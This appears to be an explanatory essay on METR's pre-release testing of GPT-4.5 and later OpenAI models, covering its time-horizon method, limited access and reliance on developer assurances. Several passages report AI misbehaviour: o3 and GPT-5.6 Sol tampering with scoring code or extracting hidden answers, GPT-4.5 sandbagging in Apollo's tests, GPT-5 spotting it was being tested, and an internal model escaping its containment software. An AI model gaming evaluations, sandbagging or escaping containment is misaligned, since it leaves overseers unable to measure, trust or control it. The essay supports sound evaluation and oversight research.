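# METR's evaluation of GPT-4.5 and the limits of pre-deployment access

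## METR, its measure of task length, and outside testing before February 2025

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers run these tests themselves, and some also give outsiders access to the model. In February 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, access to an unreleased version of GPT-4.5. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 30 minutes. It used a new method for this estimate and did not publish a full account of the method until March. Before it received access to GPT-4.5, METR had dealt with the large AI companies for two years, mostly informally.

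### From ARC Evals to METR

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023.

METR has mainly studied what AI agents can do on their own. An agent here is a model that works on a computer over many steps, running commands and reading the results, rather than answering a single question. METR describes a range from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. The concern behind the work is that people could lose control of systems more capable than they are.

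METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies whose models it tests. Whatever its funding, it also depends on those companies for permission to test their unreleased models.

This work did not make METR an auditor. In its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to think it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the early tests as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or as research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of this work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform release decisions.

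The team's access was also limited. According to OpenAI's description of the GPT-4 test, which the post quotes, the team received several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further on particular tasks. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. Those improvements were directly relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require testers to fine-tune and test the final model.

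### Access from GPT-4 to o1

The GPT-4 and Claude tests, dated March 2023, are the oldest entry in the list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The next entry, dated August 2024, is GPT-4o, which METR tested after its launch. OpenAI reported the results in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the document it published with the model to report safety tests. METR tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use, and compared it with people working under different time limits. It found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. OpenAI's own tests were consistent with this. In 100 trials of tasks related to a model copying itself and acquiring resources, GPT-4o completed some steps but never a whole task.

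The next test, of OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, was less reassuring. OpenAI released both models, which reason at length before they answer, in September 2024. METR found that neither exceeded the best public model it had already evaluated, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities." That qualification matters more than the finding, and explaining it requires two terms. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and improving the scaffold is a large part of it.

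METR had the models for about ten days. In that time, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. The models' reasoning and planning also looked strong to the people reading the transcripts. A model may be able to repair a bug but fail because it writes its command in a format the scaffold cannot parse. METR calls such failures spurious because someone who wanted the model to succeed could probably remove them.

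*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later METR paper, shows more clearly how much a scaffold can change without altering the model itself. With the standard scaffold, the model proposes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. The o1 models seemed to handle tools poorly and respond badly to feedback, so METR gave them their own scaffolds. The one for o1 has the model draft a plan, propose three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and score all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the best average score.

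A model that fails a task on a test might succeed with a different scaffold or on another attempt, so test scores give only a lower bound on its ability. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound, because users will have months to find better scaffolds than the testers found in days. One remedy is to give testers an advantage over later users, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version that has not been trained to refuse requests. The testers of GPT-4 could not fine-tune it.

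The other remedy is time to find and fix spurious failures. METR's *Resources*, its guide to evaluating autonomous abilities, includes an elicitation procedure in which testers do this during the test. METR hoped that a small, experienced team that was already set up could complete it within a month. According to the guide, testers can overrate a model by excusing a genuine failure as spurious, or underrate it by missing a weakness they could have fixed. The procedure also doesn't resolve the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because a better scaffold helps only if the model is trying to do well.

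For o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, METR again tested a version other than the public one, this time an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). METR again classed many of the failures as spurious, and one of its researchers estimated from experience with previous models that modest effort would fix about half of them. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a pre-release version of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

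Outside testers can sometimes evaluate a model without its developer's cooperation, but only after its release. METR did this in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), testing a copy that another company hosted. That company could host the model because DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### How the 50% time horizon works

By the end of 2024 METR had hundreds of results showing that a given model had passed a given task, but no good way to summarize them. A score of 40% on a set of tasks means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. Kwa and colleagues proposed using a unit that people already understand, time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model runs.

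METR assembled 170 tasks to measure it. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and include fixing a bug in a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

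Professionals with about five years' experience on average then did the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much. The eight-hour problems have a fixed length, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

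The model attempts each task about eight times. A program marks each attempt a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, a threshold set at human performance divides the two. Finally a logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the model's chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{model}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{model}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

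Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human time for the task, $h_{\text{model}}$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta_{\text{model}}$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The regression fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's record, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half.

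The logarithm gives equal ratios of time equal effects, so doubling a task's length from 10 minutes to 20 adds as much difficulty for the model as doubling it from 10 hours to 20. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, uses logarithms to base 2. This is convenient because the slope is then the effect of each doubling in length.

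Suppose a model has a horizon of 30 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling (a value invented for this example). A 7.5-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the chance of success is about 77%. At 30 minutes, the chance is 50%. A two-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the quantity is −1.2 and the chance is about 23%.

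This model would therefore fail almost one in four tasks that take a person under eight minutes but still complete some that take two hours, so a "30-minute horizon" does not mean that it can do everything a person can do in half an hour. With the same slope, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about six minutes. This is consistent with the real data, in which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

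On this scale, GPT-4o scored about 9 minutes, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 minutes, and o1 39 minutes. The error bars for each model are wide because tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for a machine. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than the estimate for any single model.

### What the minutes leave out

The tasks are tidier than most work. A program has to be able to score them, so they rarely require judgment about what a good result would be. They involve no other agents, their environments are mostly static, and few of them penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a drop of about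 8 percentage points in success rate, after accounting for task length. Models improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so the tidiness of the tasks casts more doubt on the level of the horizon than on its growth, at least within the range of messiness that METR could test.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on a handful of real issues from its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve these issues as the staff who maintained the code. One issue required only adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, a contractor needed an hour and a half, and the models failed all of roughly 30 attempts. Overall, the models' results fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'. A 30-minute horizon therefore refers to tasks that take 30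 minutes for a capable person new to the project, which someone who works on it every day might finish in five.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using a later set of 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o's 9-minute horizon and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-minute horizon both fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the difference in ability was probably smaller than the difference in minutes suggests.

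Elicitation also remains a problem. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each got two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold work, while the other models got an existing scaffold with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound".

### The January 2025 argument

Even with better access and better measurements, the test would still take place just before release. In January 2025, a month before the GPT-4.5 evaluation, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because the danger is mainly to the customer, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company.

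METR notes that thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as the model exists. A company can withdraw the model from the public or stop using it internally, but neither step protects the stored weights. Employees could also misuse the model in secret. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, during training or while staff use it, by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months.

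METR called testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by outside users, but insufficient on its own. The essay's case for acting earlier is persuasive, but it gives less attention to who would make a company do so. METR worked by invitation, so it could not require this.

METR recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, and at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It said they should secure the weights of current models before developing stronger ones, and monitor how staff and AI agents use models inside the company. METR also wanted developers to publish how they decide to scale up and to disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased models. It called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some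 assurance that companies were keeping to their policies.

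## The GPT-4.5 evaluation of February 2025 and its limits

A month after arguing that testing just before release comes too late for some risks, METR tested GPT-4.5 just before its release. OpenAI released the model on February 27, 2025, as a "research preview". It was the company's largest model so far, and unlike o1 it did not reason at length before answering. This account of METR's work comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which describes the evaluation in about 200 words.

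### A week with an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI gave METR seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one it released. It also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret them. METR ran "quick experiments" on its general autonomy and AI research tasks, using a scaffold optimized for o1.

The model performed between GPT-4o and o1, which matched the benchmark numbers OpenAI had shared. Its 50% time horizon was around 30 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o and 39 for o1 on the scale METR published in March. The card's text doesn't include the number of tasks or attempts behind the estimate, or a list of the internal results METR saw. It refers readers to a forthcoming METR publication for details.

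### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI ran its own tests under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas of severe risk. One area is model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources. The table gives the main autonomy results for the version of GPT-4.5 with safety measures in place. Deep research is OpenAI's agent for long research tasks, and o3-mini is a small reasoning model.

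| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4.5 | Other OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coding | Solve 18 problems like those in OpenAI's job interviews | 79% | Deep research the same, o3-mini higher |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real issues in existing software | 38% | Deep research 30 points higher |
| Agentic tasks | Complete steps toward acquiring resources, such as setting up a server that runs an AI model | 40% | Deep research 38 points higher |
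| MLE-bench | Win at least a bronze medal in machine-learning competitions | 11% | o1, o3-mini and deep research the same |
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | Do paid freelance programming jobs | 20% | o1 slightly lower, deep research about 46% |

GPT-4.5 did about as well as the reasoning models on short interview problems but much worse than deep research on most of the longer tasks. OpenAI cautioned that the interview problems take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year.

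OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the model Low for autonomy and cybersecurity, and Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the scorecard on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could deploy any model rated Medium or below once its safety measures were in place. A Medium rating for autonomy would therefore not have stopped the release. OpenAI did not say whether, or how much, METR's estimate affected the rating.

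The original card also contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted it within hours, for reasons that were unclear to the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (Kahn, in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). The AI newsletter Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* post disputed the sentence on the grounds that this was the largest model the public had ever been able to test. GPT-4.5 was at the frontier in scale, but it was behind o1 on most of OpenAI's risk tests.

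### From the score to a safety judgment

METR did not declare GPT-4.5 safe, and the METR section of the card warns against drawing that conclusion from the score. A reader could easily do so, because a model that completes half-hour tasks only half the time seems unable to do anything catastrophic on its own. But the section says that tests of a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances". It suggests that stronger assurances may require testing during development, testing for sandbagging, and accounting for known gaps in elicitation.

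The step from the score to safety rests on five premises:

- The checkpoint METR tested performs like the released model.
- The score is close to the best the model can do.
- The model was not sandbagging.
- The tasks track abilities that could cause serious harm.
- The danger begins at release.

OpenAI's own tests show how much scores could differ between two checkpoints of GPT-4.5. OpenAI tested the model before and after adding safety measures, and calls these versions pre-mitigation and post-mitigation. Safety training often lowers scores because the model starts refusing, and refusals took GPT-4.5 to zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats. On the agentic tasks, though, the pre-mitigation version scored 25% and the post-mitigation version 40%. OpenAI did not explain the rise. Some of it may be chance, and the two versions were only three points apart on SWE-bench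 Verified.

A gap of that size could matter a great deal to a time horizon. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds of success, from 1:3 to 2:3. In METR's formula that adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the quantity inside $\sigma$. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling invented for the earlier example, this is worth

$$\frac{0.69}{0.6} \approx 1.16 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{1.16} \approx 2.2,$$

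so a horizon of 30 minutes would become one of about 67 minutes. OpenAI's tasks are not METR's, and this only indicates the scale of the problem.

The card doesn't specify which version METR's checkpoint resembled. Testing checkpoints drew criticism two months later, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. According to a summary in The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true of METR's checkpoint, but an outsider without the final model has to take OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI ran a last automated round of its own tests on the launched model, but the card mentions no such rerun by METR.

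METR's guide allows about a month for elicitation, but METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and used a scaffold built around the behavior of a different kind of model. Kwa and colleagues later sorted 32 failed o1 runs and found that in half of them the model had abandoned the task too early. If GPT-4.5 had its own characteristic way of failing, METR had little time to discover it and adapt the scaffold.

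The match with OpenAI's results is less reassuring than it looks because, for the agentic tasks, OpenAI also used a simple harness (the software that runs the model's commands) written for o1. If GPT-4.5 handled o1's format badly, both organizations would have scored it too low and their results would still have agreed. This is an inference, since neither OpenAI nor METR reported such a weakness in the card. It also can't explain why GPT-4.5 tied with o1 on MLE-bench, where OpenAI ran both models in AIDE, a different agent. OpenAI says it tried several elicitation methods, including custom scaffolds where relevant, but still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

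Apollo Research, another outside tester, found direct evidence that GPT-4.5 could sandbag, or underperform on purpose. In six tests, it told the model to pursue a goal strongly in situations where scheming was the most effective way to reach it. GPT-4.5 sandbagged on multiplication questions in one test, though less consistently than o1. In three others it did not scheme at all, whereas o1 schemed in all six.

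Apollo designed these situations to elicit sandbagging, and nothing in the card suggests that METR's tasks gave the model a similar incentive. Sandbagging is probably the least serious doubt about this score, but METR did not rule it out in its week of testing. METR's results could agree with OpenAI's even if the model had sandbagged in both sets of tests.

METR measured how well the model works alone on software and research problems, but GPT-4.5's more worrying results were on other abilities. In one OpenAI test, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, against 24% for deep research. It also talked GPT-4o into handing over money in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model OpenAI compared. Its Medium rating for biological threats came from its ability to help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.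 A time horizon has almost no bearing on these abilities, because a person would be doing much of the work.

Even for autonomous work, the 50% success level is statistically convenient but has no special connection to danger. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same week as GPT-4.5, a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. The stricter 80% standard is more appropriate for an attack that one mistake would expose, while a much lower success rate is enough when failure has no consequences. With the same invented slope, a model with a 30-minute horizon would finish a four-hour task about 14% of the time, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

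Real attempts are not fully independent, so retrying helps less than the simple calculation implies. In METR's later data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Someone misusing the model would therefore do better to change the scaffold or the task than to retry.

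OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 throughout training, before METR received it. Interconnects guessed that the model had finished training long before, since its knowledge stopped in 2023, and that OpenAI had been using it to help train other models. The post offers no inside information, but if the guess is right, METR's test came after much of the exposure to pre-release harm that its January essay had warned about. The post also suggested that OpenAI might train reasoning models on top of GPT-4.5. A score for GPT-4.5 would not set an upper limit on what those models could do.

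Better evidence comes from a later and far more capable system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that staff were using internally, under monitoring, and that behaved in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in the software meant to contain it, then posted its work on a public website. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. GPT-4.5 was much less likely to do anything like this, but the case is enough to reject the general premise that a model can do no harm until the public has it.

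### Checking the developer's own results

In the card, METR called it promising for outside evaluators to verify a developer's internal results. The developer has usually had months to work with the model, including versions that outsiders never see, and can do far more elicitation. An outsider with a week can't repeat that work, but it can read the results, ask how the developer obtained them and run a few tests to check them. According to the card, the shared results and context made METR's findings on GPT-4.5 more robust.

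This kind of agreement is evidence that the developer reported its numbers honestly and made no major error in producing them. It is weaker evidence that the developer ran the right tests, or ran them well. To judge that, a reviewer has to examine the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how much an external review can find without testing the model. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a published argument by Google DeepMind that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. One step of the argument was that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. The reviewers countered that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

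The same reviewers were limited by having to work from what Google DeepMind chose to publish. They had no model of the system under review, so they couldn't tell whether the argument covered the language model alone or also its tools and scaffolds. They had not seen a detailed hazard analysis, if Google DeepMind had done one. They also had to supply their own definition of "severe harm".

METR had more help from OpenAI than these reviewers had from Google DeepMind, but it too saw only what the developer selected. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the subset. An unfavorable result could be missing for an innocent reason, such as a broken test, or because someone preferred not to share it, and spot-checking the remaining numbers wouldn't reveal which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria "rather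 than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". It notes that developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments of non-public information, and what assessors publish.

OpenAI kept this discretion in its later safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to work with outside testers of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and good testers are available. An outside evaluator with a week still does better to verify internal results than to rush through a full evaluation. Verification would be much more useful if the evaluator could first see a complete list of the tests the developer had run and choose which to check.

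### Why a rough measurement may have been enough

The strongest defense of the evaluation is that it did not need to be precise. The public had been using o1 since December, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out a few days before GPT-4.5, so anyone who wanted an AI agent for harmful work already had better options. On this view, METR only had to establish that GPT-4.5 was weaker than a model already on the market, and an error of ten or twenty minutes in its estimated time horizon would not have changed the decision.

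The statistics partly support this. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in different models' time horizons are highly correlated, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's score. A ranking of two models on the same tasks is therefore more reliable than either model's time horizon in minutes.

But GPT-4.5 and o1 were close. With the same invented slope, the difference between horizons of 30 and 39 minutes amounts to about six percentage points in success rate on a half-hour task, less than the 15 points between OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4.5 on its agentic tasks. The scaffold also favored o1, since METR had built it for that model. GPT-4.5 slightly outperformed o1 on freelance programming and led on persuasion. The comparison also relies on o1 having been safe to release, although METR's test of that model had similar limits.

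A better argument is that GPT-4.5 was far from dangerous. To forecast when AI might be capable of catastrophic actions, Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one month of human work, about 167 hours, which is more than 300 times GPT-4.5's score. Danger could begin well short of a month, but a better scaffold and a stronger checkpoint would together have had to multiply GPT-4.5's horizon many times over to bring it close. A quick test was therefore probably adequate for autonomous action in February 2025. The same test would be much less reassuring for a model with a horizon of days, or one stronger than anything already released.

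## Access and results in METR's later tests, April 2025 to September 2026

After GPT-4.5, METR tested four more generations of OpenAI models before their release, and OpenAI usually gave it more access than before. METR revised its tasks during this period, so the time horizons in the table are only roughly comparable.

| OpenAI model | Time METR had | What OpenAI provided besides the model | 50% time horizon |
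|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days | Some internal test results | About 30 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 15 days | Some internal test results | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 weeks | The model's reasoning in some tests, written assurances | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks | The model's reasoning in some tests, written assurances, benchmark scores | 2 hours 42 minutes |
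| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | The model's reasoning, a version called "railfree", a guide to OpenAI's scaffold, updated assurances | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |

### Longer tests and visible reasoning

The main improvement in METR's access to o3 and the smaller o4-mini was more time. METR's work took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. That is about half the time METR's own guide allows for elicitation. METR again tested earlier checkpoints and saw only a subset of OpenAI's results.

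Both models did better than any other public model METR had measured, and better than METR's trend had predicted. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model has to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring code instead, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded almost no time. METR scored successful cheating as zero.

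A model that fakes high scores might also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers.

METR could do this in some of its tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI says took three weeks. A monitor built on o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. Once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR concluded that a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these, but that GPT-5 very probably couldn't do so consistently without being caught.

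METR also sorted GPT-5's failures, which it had little time to do for GPT-4.5. The model never completed at least seven of the tasks, and METR was confident that those failures were genuine. The time horizon therefore reflected some real limits, although its 95% confidence interval ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically deceive them about its abilities, or keep itself running independently of people. It expected the same of somewhat better models. Having three weeks and access to the model's reasoning improved the test but did not make it happen any earlier. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

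### Developer assurances

METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about GPT-5 because no test could show some of what it needed to know. The answers are developer assurances, meaning statements by a developer about its model that a tester relies on but cannot check. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that they increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

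OpenAI answered the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs. METR published a summary of the answers, matched to the assumptions they supported:

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or mislead testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
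| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
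| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and let it touch security-critical functions only with some human oversight |
| METR's upper limit for the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about this |

METR had not independently verified any of these statements and assumed they were true for its assessment, but it could test some of them indirectly. When it ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's own programming scaffold, the time horizon was below an hour, so METR's scaffold was apparently not limiting the model's performance. The model's score was also close to the trend.

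The statements about training are harder for an outside evaluator to test. If a developer penalizes suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of its chain of thought while still acting on it. METR would then see no sign of sandbagging even if the model was sandbagging. The chain of thought is therefore good evidence only if OpenAI's account of the training is true.

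METR also read much less reasoning than it had for GPT-5. It examined 81 transcripts, only 31 of them from the kind of tasks used to measure the time horizon. The connection that displayed the reasoning had no guarantee that OpenAI wouldn't retain the data. That may explain the small number, since a tester has good reason to keep its tasks from the developer. METR's monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

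The schedule was also tight. The evaluation nominally lasted two weeks, but METR had to produce most of its main results in much less time. It received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a second one on November 7, which OpenAI declared final on November 11. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

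METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the estimate could be far too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing both gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

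### Projecting six months ahead

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was mainly about models that OpenAI had not yet built. METR had argued in January that serious harm can occur before a release, so it asked how capable OpenAI's systems might become over the six months to April 2026. For GPT-5, it had asked only whether its conclusions would hold after another improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR came to see this as circular, because it limited the risk by assuming a limit on the improvement. Using a six-month period avoids that assumption.

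To make the projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It moved each starting point back 60 days, since OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for that long. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours, and used that figure as its upper limit.

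At that level, a model would still fail at least half the time on projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as writing an efficient solver for a difficult board game. METR argued that this was too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold. If people must spend more than a tenth of the original working time reviewing and correcting a model's code, they can't finish ten times as fast, even if the model writes the code instantly. METR also expected that a model would need to be far more reliable to survive on its own while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

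Benchmark scores had tended to overstate what models could do in real work. METR's randomized trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although models then had time horizons of about an hour. This supports treating the projection as an upper limit, but the trial tested how well people worked with AI, and a model that needs less supervision might not cause the same slowdown.

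The projection addresses part of the January criticism because, unlike a score for a finished model, it gives a developer some warning before the next model exists. But it depends on the trend continuing, and METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. A breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and OpenAI's own staff are best placed to see one coming. METR's confidence in the 20-hour limit rested partly on confidential information from the company, so readers could not fully check the reasoning.

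### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

By mid-2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In November 2025 it had calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best result of any model on every task would have a time horizon of about 10 hours, even though this method inflates the score by picking the luckiest runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

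Later that month METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had removed several obstacles METR faced with GPT-4.5. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR still did not get a usable time horizon, because the model cheated too often.

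METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold, though it noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

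The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

- If they count as failures, METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.
- If METR drops them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had multiplied the time horizon by about 1.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol it multiplied it by at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling invented for the earlier examples, an 11.3-hour task would go from a 50% chance of success to

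$$\sigma(4.6 \times 0.6) \approx 94\%.$$

None of the three rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for such a capable model. Even the 11.3-hour figure is not a safe lower bound, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

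Depending on which rule is chosen, GPT-5.6 Sol is either far short of or well past the 167-hour marker that Kwa and colleagues used for possibly catastrophic abilities. The result also can't show whether METR's November projection held, because the usual estimate is below the 20-hour limit but its interval extends to twice that limit.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgment is reasonable, but it depends more on OpenAI than the GPT-4.5 estimate did, because in that case OpenAI's results supported a measurement METR had made itself.

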